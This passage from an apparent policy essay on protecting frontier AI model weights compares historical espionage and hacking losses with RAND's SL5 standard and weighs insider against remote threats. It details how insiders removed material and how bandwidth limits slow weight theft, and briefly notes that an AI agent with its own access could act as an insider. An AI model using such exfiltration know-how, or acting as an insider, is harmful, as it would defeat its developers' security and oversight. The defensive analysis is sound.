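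Two pieces of evidence suggest that the documents were genuine. The BBC's Russian service examined them in the week after the break-in, according to Computing's *Russian FSB intelligence agency contractor hacked*. Security Affairs' *0v1ru$ Hackers Breach FSB Contractor SyTech and Expose Russian Intel Projects* noted that the leaked files specified the same version of Tor that researchers had already found on 25 malicious Tor servers, 18 of them in Russia. The match supports the documents' authenticity but doesn't prove it, because a forger who had read the researchers' findings could have copied the version number.

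The size of the theft is less certain. News reports put it at 7.5 terabytes, but *Possible information leakage affects FSB* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, treats that figure as the hackers' claim and calls the intrusion "alleged". CERT-EU's *Russian FSB's projects leaks by hacktivists* (2019) says the data "reportedly" leaked. If the figure is right, activists took as much data as the weights of a very large model contain, apparently without any government's help.

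The BBC, as quoted by Business Insider, described the breach as possibly "the largest data leak" in the history of the Russian special services' work on the internet. That refers to the amount of data, not the harm. The hackers broke into a supplier, and nobody has shown that they got into the FSB's own networks. The theft is therefore more like the attacks on the firms that vetted staff for OPM than the Vault 7 loss. It is also a poor test of whether severe punishment deters theft, because the hackers were outsiders who may have been beyond the FSB's reach.

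In 2023 news organisations reported on the Vulkan files, internal documents from another Moscow contractor that worked for Russia's military and security services. The documents came from an anonymous source. The two cases suggest that reliance on contractors is a weakness for Russian services as well as American ones.

### What harsher control changes

Harsh control probably makes secrets more dangerous to steal and harder to deliver, as Mitrokhin's eight-year wait suggests, but it may also give more people a reason to steal them. Ericson cites a retired CIA officer's view that America's adversaries produce far more unhappy people than America does, and therefore more potential recruits. People in an open society can complain publicly or vote for someone else, while a Soviet officer had no legal way to oppose the system.

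Mitrokhin fits this argument well, since reading the KGB's files had turned him against the agency. But the argument comes from people whose job was to recruit the other side's officers, and it doesn't explain every kind of loss. Williams wanted money, and Schulte was angry with his managers. Either motive could arise under any government. Americans also volunteered to spy for Moscow, despite having elections and a free press.

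Nobody can tell from public evidence which effect is larger. A fair comparison would need the number of people on each side with access to secrets, how long they had access and how many of them stole something. Even the number of thefts is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the public learns of half of all American losses but only one in 20 Russian ones. Ten known American cases and two known Russian ones would then represent 20 and 40 actual losses, so the Russian side would have lost more despite having fewer known cases.

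There are good reasons to expect such a gap. A US agency may have to explain a loss in court or to Congress, while Russian services face far less pressure to admit one. Western services also hide their gains. After Mitrokhin reached Britain, SIS restricted knowledge of his information, partly so that Russia could not rescue agents who were under investigation. If he had not made publication a condition of his help, the public might still not know about him.

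Publication of a secret also doesn't show when a rival service first obtained it. The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed* (2018) notes that some Western agencies may have had copies of the manuals before an American editor published articles about them.

Some KGB secrets reached the West without a disloyal officer leaking them. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Soviet Defector Who Did the Most Damage* contrasts Mitrokhin's notes with two other major sources on Soviet espionage, the Venona decryptions and the Vassiliev Notebooks. American codebreakers produced the Venona decryptions by decoding KGB messages. The Vassiliev Notebooks drew on documents that the KGB itself gave a researcher as part of a book deal.

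The information that Western governments did publish about Mitrokhin also suited them. SIS chose Andrew, who had a security clearance, to edit the material, and argued that this would let it keep control of the papers. Mitrokhin told the Intelligence and Security Committee that he was unhappy with the result because he had wanted everything published. He had hoped above all to show Russians what the KGB had done to their country. Engelsberg Ideas' *How Mitrokhin waged war from the archives* says the book had little effect in Russia, while Western services were more interested in operations against their own countries.

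In its response to the committee, the British government said one of the material's "key messages" was that Russian spies had long found the UK an extremely difficult target. That may well be true, but the government had decided which parts of the archive to release, and outsiders cannot check the claim against the notes that remain classified.

The Soviet and Russian cases show that harsh control is not enough to prevent major losses, though it may still reduce them. Whether it does makes little practical difference to an AI company, because the company can't threaten its staff with anything like what Mitrokhin faced and would still have to check what they take out of the building. A limit on outgoing data, for example, would not stop someone from leaving with handwritten notes on training methods in a jacket pocket.

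## Insiders or remote intrusion: which has cost agencies more

Mitrokhin carried his notes out past the guards, while hackers took SyTech's files remotely. An AI company has to decide how much to spend on guarding against each kind of theft. Insiders seem to be the greater danger, because so many of the best-known losses involved someone who already had access. That impression depends on how one classifies the doubtful cases and on how many losses never became public.

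### Sorting the cases

Motives are often unclear, and nobody may know who ended up with the secrets. The categories below therefore depend mainly on how the secrets left their owner's control:

- A recruited spy is an insider who takes secrets for a foreign service that he is in contact with, whichever of them made the first approach.
- A self-motivated leaker is an insider who takes secrets on his own initiative and publishes, sells or gives them away.
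- A careless remover is an insider who takes secrets home with no known plan to pass them on.
- A remote intruder breaks in over a network, as at OPM.
- A supplier compromise gives an outsider a way in through a trusted supplier, as with SolarWinds.
- A mixed case combines several of these routes, or has good evidence for more than one.
- An unknown case has no established route.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Mitrokhin counts as a leaker because he had no contact with a foreign service while he was copying, although he eventually gave his notes to British intelligence. Williams, who sold to a broker, also counts as a leaker. Pho counts as a careless remover, although an intruder may later have copied the files from his home computer. The definitions assume that insiders are people, but an AI agent with its own access could also act as one.

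### Walker, Ames and Hanssen

Three Americans who spied for Moscow count as recruited spies, although all three volunteered.

John Walker, a Navy radioman with access to codes, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967, when he walked into its embassy in Washington. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and kept selling secrets after he retired. His former wife reported him to the FBI in 1984, and agents arrested him in 1985. The case led the Defense Department to set up a research centre on betrayals of trust, now called the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) puts Walker's spying at 20 years, though the dates make it closer to 17.

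Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources in 1985. The CIA soon noticed that its sources were disappearing, but it took nearly nine years to find out why. Investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Herbig lists only four American spies who made $1 million or more, including Ames and Walker.

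Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. He continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. The FBI spent years suspecting an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on him, including a recording of his voice.

The decisive evidence against the three came from a former wife, bank records and a Russian source, not from a security system detecting that secrets were leaving. Most of their spying predated modern user activity monitoring, so their success is not evidence that such monitoring would fail. But their cases do show that a foreign service can get extremely valuable secrets without first having to find a way into the agency, if someone with access offers them.

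### The 2008 infection of military networks

Hostile software has also reached classified US networks from outside. *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict* reports that in 2008 someone in the Middle East used a flash drive to move data from an unclassified military network to a classified one, and that the drive carried malicious software with it. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, revealed the incident two years later. He called it the most significant breach ever of US military computers (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*).

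NSA analysts found the software on SIPRNet, the network from which Manning later copied diplomatic cables, and on JWICS, which carries top secret material (Lawfare, summarising the Washington Post's account). *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the first sign was a signal from inside the classified network, where the software was trying to contact its creator.

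Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but the public evidence for this is weak. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reported that some of the troops who had worked to contain the software found it hard to support the claim that the attack was deliberate. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) called the program "relatively unsophisticated". A state could still have been responsible, since states have no reason to use their best tools when a simple one is enough.

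It is also unclear what the Pentagon lost. Dark Reading's *Pentagon Confirms Flash Drive Breached Military Network* noted that Lynn gave no details of the information compromised. He wrote that the software created a position from which data "could be transferred" abroad, which is weaker than saying that data was transferred. The infection proves that hostile code can cross the air gap around a classified network, but it does not prove that any secrets were taken.

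The incident is best classed as mixed, because an outsider supplied the code but someone with access, who may not have known what was on the drive, carried it in.

### The cases side by side

The table sets these cases beside the main losses from other organisations. Many of the detection times are estimates.

| Case | Route | Volume | Time to detection | What revealed the loss | Classified system? |
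|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, US Navy | Recruited spy | Codes; total unknown | About 17 years | His former wife | Yes |
| Ames, CIA | Recruited spy | Names of sources; total unknown | Sources soon missed; nearly 9 years to his arrest | Lost sources, then bank records | Yes |
| Hanssen, FBI | Recruited spy | Thousands of pages | About 21 years, with breaks in the spying | A former Russian officer | Yes |
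| Mitrokhin, KGB | Self-motivated leaker | Over 2,000 typed pages in his first delivery | Probably over 20 years | Not known | Yes (paper files) |
| Manning, US Army | Self-motivated leaker | About 250,000 cables, plus other files | About 4 months | A hacker she confided in | Yes |
| Snowden, NSA | Self-motivated leaker | About 1.5 million documents | Nearly 11 months | His absence and press reports | Yes |
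| Schulte, CIA | Self-motivated leaker | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About 10½ months | WikiLeaks | Yes |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Self-motivated leaker | Not established | About a year | Posts that spread online | Yes |
| Williams, Trenchant | Self-motivated leaker | At least 8 exploit components | About 30 months | Its code in a broker's hands | No, but isolated |
| Martin, several agencies | Careless remover | Up to 50 terabytes, not all classified | Nearly 20 years | Not public | Yes |
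| Pho, NSA | Careless remover | Unknown | About 6 years | Not public | Yes |
| OPM | Remote intruder | Records on about 22 million people | At least 11 months | A contractor on its security team | No |
| SyTech, FSB contractor | Remote intruder | 7.5 terabytes, by the hackers' account | Very short | The hackers | Contractor's network |
| SolarWinds | Supplier compromise | Unknown; nine federal agencies affected | Up to nearly 9 months | FireEye | No known classified loss |
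| Microsoft key | Supplier compromise | 60,000 State Department emails, plus others | About a month | State Department staff | No |
| 2008 infection | Mixed | Not public | Not public | NSA analysts | Yes |
| CIA websites | Mixed | Identities of dozens of informants | Up to 4 years | Missing informants | No, open internet |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | A collection of hacking tools | Unknown | The group's posts, if not earlier signs | Unknown |
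| Buckeye | Unknown | A few hacking tools | Unknown | Symantec | Unknown |

Eleven of these losses came from classified systems, counting the KGB's paper archive as one. Insiders caused all of them except the 2008 infection. None of the four losses to remote intruders or through suppliers is known to have come from a classified system.

Separation from outside networks seems to matter more than official classification. Trenchant's code was apparently not classified, but the company kept it on an isolated network, and an insider took it. SyTech did secret work on a network that hackers could reach, and they broke in.

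Insiders who stayed quiet also went undetected much longer than those who published. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all came to light within about a year. Of the other insiders, Williams was detected soonest, after 30 months.

In these cases, technical monitoring worked better against outsiders than against insiders. Security staff at OPM, the State Department and the NSA each noticed unusual activity that led them to an intrusion or infection. The cause of discovery is public for eight of the eleven insiders, and none of those eight was exposed by an alarm for unusual copying.

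### Moving the Shadow Brokers case

The Shadow Brokers case could fit several categories. If an insider supplied the tools, or a thief took them from Martin's house, insiders would account for 11 of 12 losses from classified systems. If a thief got them from Pho's computer, the case would be mixed. If they came from a staging server, the case would count among the losses from connected systems and strengthen the reverse pattern.

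The table would change most if someone had broken into the NSA's internal network. Insiders would still account for 10 of 12 losses from classified systems, but the table would include its first purely remote theft from such a system. That would refute any claim that separation always keeps intruders out.

The move would also change the comparison of harm more than the count, because a single remote theft would then have contributed to the WannaCry attack. But that damage can't be measured in the same units as the betrayal of Ames's sources or the exposure of 22 million people in OPM's files. Insiders clearly account for more of the known losses from classified systems, but nobody can say with confidence that they have also caused more total harm.

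### PERSEREC's studies of American spies

The table contains famous cases, which may be unusual. In a larger PERSEREC study, Herbig analysed 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but some defected, died or received immunity. The offences include classic espionage, leaks, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. Herbig grouped the offenders by when they began offending.

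| Finding | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Authorities stopped them before they passed anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Active for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

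Across all three groups, 120 of the 207 people whose route into spying is known volunteered. Foreign intelligence services directly recruited 57, a little over a quarter, and friends or relatives brought in the other 30. A defence aimed mainly at foreign recruiters would therefore miss how most of these people started spying.

Money was the most common motive, but many offenders earned little from spying. In the most recent group, 68 percent of those whose payment details are known received nothing, in some cases because the authorities stopped them first. High salaries might remove some temptation but would do little about divided loyalties or resentment.

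Some of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, may not be real. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by the end of the study, and the study omits anyone still undetected. PERSEREC's count of spies rose from 173 in its 2008 report to 209 in 2017 partly because it learned of older cases.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined more closely how people take material out. It covers 83 people who had removed Defense Department information or other resources, and who were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. The sample overlaps with Herbig's, so adding the two totals would count some people twice. Forty-seven had volunteered to supply someone, and 24 had been recruited at some point.

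Only nine of the 83 people appear to have chosen a job or career to take material. The rest seem to have turned against their employer, or given in to temptation, after joining. A background check at hiring cannot detect a decision the person has not yet made.

It is publicly known how 45 people removed material. Seventeen hid it in a bag or other container, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten used email or fax. Another ten memorised the information, which no search can stop. That method would not work for terabytes of model weights, because nobody could memorise them.

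In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Jaros and colleagues also found that 21 people had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing. These figures support training staff to report concerns, but they don't show how many false alarms such reports would produce, since many honest employees also behave oddly after a demotion or a divorce.

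Neither study can settle whether insiders cause more losses than remote intruders, because both samples largely exclude people who had no inside access or help.

### Why the count may mislead

Insiders such as Schulte are exposed when the material they took is published, but intruders who publish nothing may stay hidden. Arrests also bring insiders to public attention, since a disloyal employee may end up in an American court and an intruder working from Moscow or Beijing probably won't. Victims can keep an intrusion secret, as the Pentagon did for two years after its computers were infected in 2008.

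The table lists ten insider losses from classified systems and one infection. If outside intrusions were equally common, insider losses would have to be about ten times as likely to become public. Excluding the four insiders who leaked to the press or online lowers the ratio to six to one. Visibility could differ by that much, so the table can't establish how rare successful intrusions are.

Undetected insiders are missing from the public record too. Hanssen and Martin each went undiscovered for around 20 years, and others may never have been found. Correcting for hidden losses would therefore add both insider and remote cases. Insiders have probably caused most thefts from well-separated networks, since they already have access that a remote intruder would have to gain, but the true ratio of insider to remote thefts may be much less than ten to one.

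Separation may also push attackers toward insiders, since a state that can't reach a network from outside has more reason to recruit someone who works on it. This probably explains only part of the insider losses, because in PERSEREC's figures more spies volunteered than were recruited by foreign services. Still, a foreign service that can't reach the network may be more willing to accept a volunteer's offer.

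Unclassified systems are easier targets. The Washington Times (2010) reported that most of the thousands of attempted intrusions into US government computers each day were aimed at unclassified networks. Many of these attempts may have been trivial or unsuccessful, but the report is consistent with the losses at OPM and the State Department.

Herbig asks whether governments will still need spies once they can break into each other's networks and take what they want. They may need far fewer to get information from connected systems, but someone may still have to carry material out of isolated ones.

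### Where a defender should spend

If the public record is roughly right about isolated networks, a company that has isolated its weights should spend its next security money mainly on protecting against insiders. Jaros and colleagues recommend random physical inspections and fewer places where staff can print or copy critical material. In 1985, a Defense Department commission proposed making bags subject to search, but the department did not adopt this, presumably because it seemed impractical. More than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon each day. Searches are more realistic around a small room that few people need to enter.

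If many quiet intrusions are missing from the record, the company also needs people who look for intruders inside the isolated network. *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict* quotes Lynn as saying that before the 2008 infection, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

A company whose weights are still on internet-connected machines has a network more like OPM's than the CIA's. It should therefore expect outsiders to be one of the main dangers and make isolation an early budget priority.

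Each threat's share of past losses can be a poor guide to spending. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its weights to an intruder and a 5 percent chance of losing them to an insider. If isolation cuts the intruder's chance to 1 percent, insiders will account for about five-sixths of the remaining risk. Someone who saw only the later thefts might conclude that the company should have spent its money on stopping insiders instead, even though isolation removed most of the risk.

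The company can also use measures that slow both intruders and employees, such as limits on outgoing data and control of removable media. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* recounts that the military banned thumb drives after the 2008 infection, but Manning could still copy files onto discs. If the military had banned all removable media and enforced the ban, its response to malicious software might also have stopped a leaker.

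## What a list of failures can and cannot prove

The losses described so far span half a century and include the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the KGB. It is tempting to conclude that an AI company has no chance of keeping its model weights from a determined state. That may be right, but the list can't establish it without four premises:

1. The agencies aimed at a standard comparable to SL5.
2. They applied the measures that SL5 requires.
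3. They failed often.
4. AI companies are no better placed than the agencies were.

If all four premises are true, AI companies will probably fail too. How companies compare with agencies is a large question, but the other three premises have problems whatever the answer.

Few people state the whole argument, though several come close. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo said that most US national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches, and concluded that securing a system against dedicated, well-resourced attackers is "really, really hard". But he also warned against being "overly fatalistic". He thinks no security is perfect, but better security reduces the number of organisations that can attack and their chance of success. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also argues from examples of states stealing from governments and companies that had strong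 reasons to protect themselves. Its speaker was still somewhat optimistic because many more people had begun working on the problem.

In an online discussion, someone predicted that a company at SL5 would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of withstanding a top-priority Chinese operation for two years. A sceptic who used to work in formal security replied that no security measures, RAND's or others, would achieve even 80 percent unless the company never created the model. The sceptic had at first taken "top-priority" to mean the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, but after reading RAND's less extreme definition, still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file that people were using.

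### Measures the agencies did not apply

The agencies' standard was only partly comparable to SL5. RAND includes protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, but as one item on a long list. The company must also meet the requirements of all four lower levels. SL5 also requires measures such as formal verification of key hardware (a mathematical check that a design does what it should) and data-transfer rules so strict that even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room, as Manning, Snowden and Schulte all did.

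The agencies can't have applied all of SL5 and failed anyway, because some of it did not exist. RAND wrote that several SL5 requirements still needed development. It recommended new devices designed for AI models and based on hardware security modules, which let a computer use a secret key without releasing it.

The agencies also failed to adopt many simpler measures they knew about, such as limits on removable media at the NSA, two-factor authentication at OPM and user monitoring on the CIA's DevLAN. These losses show neglect, but they provide little evidence of how well the measures work, because the agencies had not put them in place.

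Neglect does not explain every loss. If Symantec is right that Buckeye rebuilt an NSA tool from captured network traffic, the NSA lost the tool by using it. Hindsight also makes neglect look easier to avoid than it is. Nevo said that every specific attack is preventable, and that the difficulty is the number of possible attacks. Investigators can usually name the measure that would have stopped a theft, but the defender had to get all the measures right beforehand. If an organisation needs 200 measures and each has a 99 percent chance of working on a given day, the chance that all of them work is about 13 percent. RAND's independent layers are meant to stop an attacker who gets through a single gap.

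### Neglect as something to expect

A pessimist can accept all of this and still expect neglect. The agencies had money, legal powers and recent embarrassments to learn from, yet they put off measures they knew they needed. A realistic forecast should assume that AI companies will sometimes do the same.

The sceptic based this point on experience with clients, who would ask for a certain level of assurance and be told that only one measure could provide it. They would then refuse that measure, adopt a much weaker one and treat it as equivalent. The sceptic expected AI companies to reject RAND's requirements for isolation and trusted suppliers in the same way.

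This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion from "SL5 can't stop a capable state" to "companies will rarely reach SL5 or stay there". If the measures don't work even when applied carefully, a company should prepare for theft or not build the model. If they work but people neglect them, outside inspectors, firm deadlines and staff who test the defences by trying to steal the weights could all help.

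The agencies' record also gives some reason to think that neglect is not inevitable. The CIA apparently kept WikiLeaks from getting the finished hacking tools on a network that was badly run in other respects, and the NSA had fully carried out some of its reforms by 2016. These modest successes suggest that an organisation can protect a few important things well while neglecting others.

### Losses out of how many?

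"Agencies failed often" is a claim about a rate, and a list of losses gives only the numerator. The denominator is how many secrets the agencies were protecting and for how long. One way to measure this is in programme-years, where one secret programme running for one year counts as one.

The same number of known losses could come from agencies that are good at keeping secrets or bad at it, depending on how many programmes they ran and for how long. Suppose the public knows of five losses. If they occurred over 1,000 programme-years, the chance of a loss was 0.5 percent a year, and a typical programme had about a 95 percent chance of keeping its secret for ten years. If they occurred over 100 programme-years, the chance of a loss was 5 percent a year, and the chance of keeping a secret for ten years was about 60 percent.

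Undetected thefts change the result again. The table assumes that every programme faces the same risk each year, and all its numbers are invented.

| Known losses | Undetected losses | Programme-years | Chance of keeping a secret for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 15 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 35% |

The public record leaves out secrets the agencies kept, such as a programme that ran for 20 years without a loss, and this makes them look worse than they are. It also leaves out thefts nobody detected, which makes the agencies look better.

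The two are also hard to tell apart, because even the owner of a secret may not know that someone has stolen it. Sometimes an answer comes decades later, when an archive opens or a defector arrives with notes.

*Security Classification of Information*, a guide to US classification practice, describes one way to estimate part of the missing denominator by counting people instead of programmes. For deliberate spying, it treats the chance that a secret reaches an adversary as proportional to the number of people who know it. The number of cleared Americans known to have spied in recent years gives a rate per person, which the guide says may be only a lower limit.

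Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a million people hold clearances and five new spies are discovered each year. A secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 0.5 percent chance of loss each year, which matches the most favourable row of the table. If only one spy in ten is ever discovered, the chance rises to about 5 percent. The method also assumes that spies are spread evenly among cleared staff, but a foreign service would concentrate on people who knew the secrets it wanted most.

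### Brundage's reply to the "security doomers"

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, gives the fullest answer to the pessimists in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for people who believe either that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth the effort.

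Brundage concedes that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. He also grants that AI systems depend on hardware and software from many suppliers, that some employees may be spies or under pressure from one, and that security slows people down. He thinks a company only a few months ahead of its rivals could not accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He rejects requiring security clearances for everyone at US AI companies, because too many essential staff are not citizens. He expects that the gradual improvements companies can manage on their own won't stop capable states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he thinks will exist very soon.

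Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the most important models, and only when the danger justifies the cost. He would not try to protect every system or most research ideas, which one person can pass to another in a sentence or two. Nearly everyone who uses a model, including most researchers, can do so without direct access to its weights. A company could therefore isolate the weights and let approved requests and answers pass through a few closely watched channels. Several people would have to agree before any weights left the data centre, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to get them out.

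He also wants companies and governments to share the cost. Governments could pay for research into more secure chips and for well-documented software that other companies could reuse. He compares this to how countries experienced in guarding nuclear weapons help others guard theirs, since almost nobody benefits when a bomb is stolen.

Brundage disputes what follows from the record of breaches, not the record itself, and says he has yet to see an argument that securing weights in this way is impossible. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims it can't be done. But the lack of such an argument doesn't show that the design would work against a top-priority operation, and nobody has tested it against one. His positive evidence is that security sometimes succeeds, and his two main examples are nuclear weapons and the secret keys behind internet encryption.

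### Nuclear weapons, root keys and Ultra

No terrorist has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York or San Francisco, although Brundage says plenty of people would like to. He credits decades of work and billions of dollars for preventing it. Armed forces have to keep the bombs ready for use at any time, so he rejects the objection that they are easy to guard because nobody uses them.

This is good evidence that governments can guard a dangerous object for decades. It is weaker evidence about secrets, because someone would notice a missing bomb but not necessarily a copied file. It also provides little evidence about the most capable states, which can build their own weapons and so have little reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal one.

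The United States had much less success keeping information about nuclear weapons secret. The Defense Science Board (1970), a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that the Soviet Union very rapidly learned of America's wartime work on these weapons, even though that work was very highly classified.

Root keys are closer to model weights because they are digital. A root certificate authority is an organisation that holds a secret key on which identity checks for many websites ultimately depend. Anyone who stole the key could impersonate those sites. Brundage says that such organisations routinely protect keys whose theft and misuse would be worth billions of dollars. He doesn't say how many root keys exist or how many attackers have tried to steal them, so we can't calculate a failure rate from this example either. Microsoft's loss of a signing key to Storm-0558 is a partial counterexample, though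 it was not a root key.

Ultra was the Allied intelligence that came from breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Thousands of people worked on it, yet Germany kept using its Enigma machines until the end of the war, and the British public did not learn the full story until the 1970s. Ultra is often cited as a secret that held, and it did hold against Germany, but John Cairncross, who worked at the British codebreaking centre, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. Whether a secret counts as kept therefore depends on the adversary. The Allies also had to keep Ultra from Germany for only a few years, until the war ended.

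Another example comes from Vannevar Bush, who directed much of America's wartime research. He thought the claim that no secret lasts very long "flies in the face of the facts", and pointed to the years of US work on detecting submarines with pulses, which stayed secret until the country needed it in the war. *Security Classification of Information* quotes him alongside the military writer Hanson Baldwin, who believed that nobody could keep a military secret for long. Nevo made a similar point to Bush's, that countries have wanted some information and never obtained it, but he gave no examples.

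These examples of kept secrets refute the claim that determined adversaries always get what they want. But they can't show how often secrets are kept, because people chose only cases where security worked, just as a list of breaches includes only cases where it failed.

### How hard the attackers were trying

SL5 concerns top-priority operations, and few of the known losses clearly involved one. No foreign state is known to have directed Manning, Snowden, Schulte or Teixeira. Ames and Hanssen gave Moscow extremely valuable secrets, but both men volunteered, so Moscow did not have to spend years trying to gain access.

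SolarWinds was a large, patient operation by a capable state. But Nevo said that China was using a flaw in the same company's software against several government agencies at about the same time, and that breaches on this scale are not especially rare. That makes SolarWinds sound more like one of RAND's standard state operations (OC4) than a top-priority one. Outsiders can't be sure which it was, because they don't know the SVR's budget or priorities.

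The best candidate for a top-priority operation is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme by making centrifuges destroy themselves. Brundage attributes the sabotage at Natanz to Israel and the United States and reports that Stuxnet cost around a billion dollars, the upper limit of the budget RAND assigns to an OC5 operation. Iran had taken serious steps to protect Natanz. According to Nevo, Stuxnet used at least four zero-day exploits and could cross into isolated networks on USB sticks.

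Stuxnet is strong evidence that a top-priority operation can get into an isolated facility. But it had to damage machines, not carry terabytes of data out. It is also a single case, known publicly because the software got in and somebody later found it. Any operations of the same size that failed are probably still secret.

Most of the known losses took modest effort, which supports both sides. If Snowden could take so much with simple methods, a foreign service probably could have too, which makes the NSA's security in 2012 look worse. But a theft through an obvious gap doesn't show what a top-priority operation could do after the organisation closed that gap.

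An average loss rate could therefore also badly mislead an AI company. Suppose again that agencies suffered five losses in 1,000 programme-years, but that top-priority attacks occurred in only ten of those years and caused all five losses. A typical programme would have a 95 percent chance of keeping its secret for ten years, but one under top-priority attack would have a 50 percent chance of keeping it for one year and a 25 percent chance of keeping it for two. The sceptic could therefore be right about SL5 even if agencies keep most of their secrets.

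### What "achievable" means

People who disagree about whether SL5 is achievable may be defining SL5 differently. If it means that nobody will ever steal the weights, the record of breaches is enough to reject a promise of SL5. But RAND asked only for protection against "most" top-priority operations.

"Achievable" can also mean that security usually holds for a set period. Government classification has a similar purpose, which *Security Classification of Information* describes as buying time. In 1970 the Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average, and advised against relying on the secrecy of vital information for more than a year. If the risk is the same each year, a five-year average implies about a two-thirds chance of lasting two years, below the 80 percent that the sceptic thought impossible for weights. The board's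 estimate also included secrets that rivals discovered for themselves, so the chance of avoiding theft alone would have been higher.

How long the weights need to stay secret depends on what the company fears. Nevo thinks the arrival of better models matters if the concern is competition between countries, though a stolen model might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. If the company fears that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the stolen model is no safer once newer ones exist.

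RAND's definition applies to each operation and sets no time period. A company with an 80 percent chance of stopping each operation would meet the definition, but if three separate operations targeted it within two years, its chance of stopping them all would be only about 51 percent.

Brundage uses a third meaning: stealing the weights should cost much more than recreating them. If a theft attempt costs $1 billion and has a 20 percent chance of success, the average cost per stolen model is $5 billion, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. By that measure, a theft on this scale would have made no financial sense in 2023. The comparison becomes less reassuring as training costs rise, and Brundage expected training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet, if they did not already.

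Stealing can also be far cheaper than rebuilding if one employee is willing to sell, however much it would cost to break in from outside. According to prosecutors, Operation Zero paid Williams only $1.3 million for at least eight exploit components.

The cost of rebuilding also varies between thieves. A rich state with plenty of chips might prefer to train its own model, while a state that can't buy enough chips has more reason to steal one. A terrorist group probably couldn't train a frontier model, so theft would be its only way to get one that the developer kept private. But it would also be a much weaker attacker than a state, and RAND expects SL3 to stop even well-resourced terrorist organisations.

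## Whether model weights are easier to guard than an agency's secrets

The pessimists assume that an AI company's job is at least as hard as an agency's. That depends partly on the organisations and partly on what they are guarding. Model weights are easier to guard in that the file is far larger than most things a spy steals and hardly anyone needs to read it. But thousands of chips use the weights day and night, and a thief who gets one complete copy has the whole model.

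The table compares weights with an agency's documents and with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that go into building a model.

| Property | Agency documents | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | From one name to millions of pages | Terabytes | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Copies | Many, on networks and on paper | At least one at every site that runs the model, plus backups | In code, documents, chats and people's heads |
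| Who has to read them | Everyone who uses them | A few people | Many researchers and engineers |
| How they are used | People read them and act on them | Chips run them continuously | Staff apply them to new models |
| How long they stay valuable | Days to decades | Perhaps months to a competitor, longer to someone planning harm | Weeks to years |
| What a partial theft yields | Whatever the stolen pages contain | Probably little | Often a complete idea |

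### How long a model takes to send

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, a thousandth of that speed, it takes about 185 days.

Two terabytes is about 130 million pages of text, by the conversion the CIA's task force used for the Vault 7 theft. A single page would cross the slower connection in about an eighth of a second, so a speed limit that delays the theft of a model for months would do nothing to protect a list of informants.

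The thief also has to stay hidden for almost the whole transfer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. That seems reasonable, since a model missing much of its data is unlikely to work properly. Someone stealing documents, by contrast, gets something useful from the first page.

The draft SL5 standard relies on this difference. Its weight enclaves contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, such as the machines that train and run the model. Each enclave is in a single building, has no direct network link to any other enclave, and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware also limits how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set that limit, but they want it to work even if nobody notices a theft.

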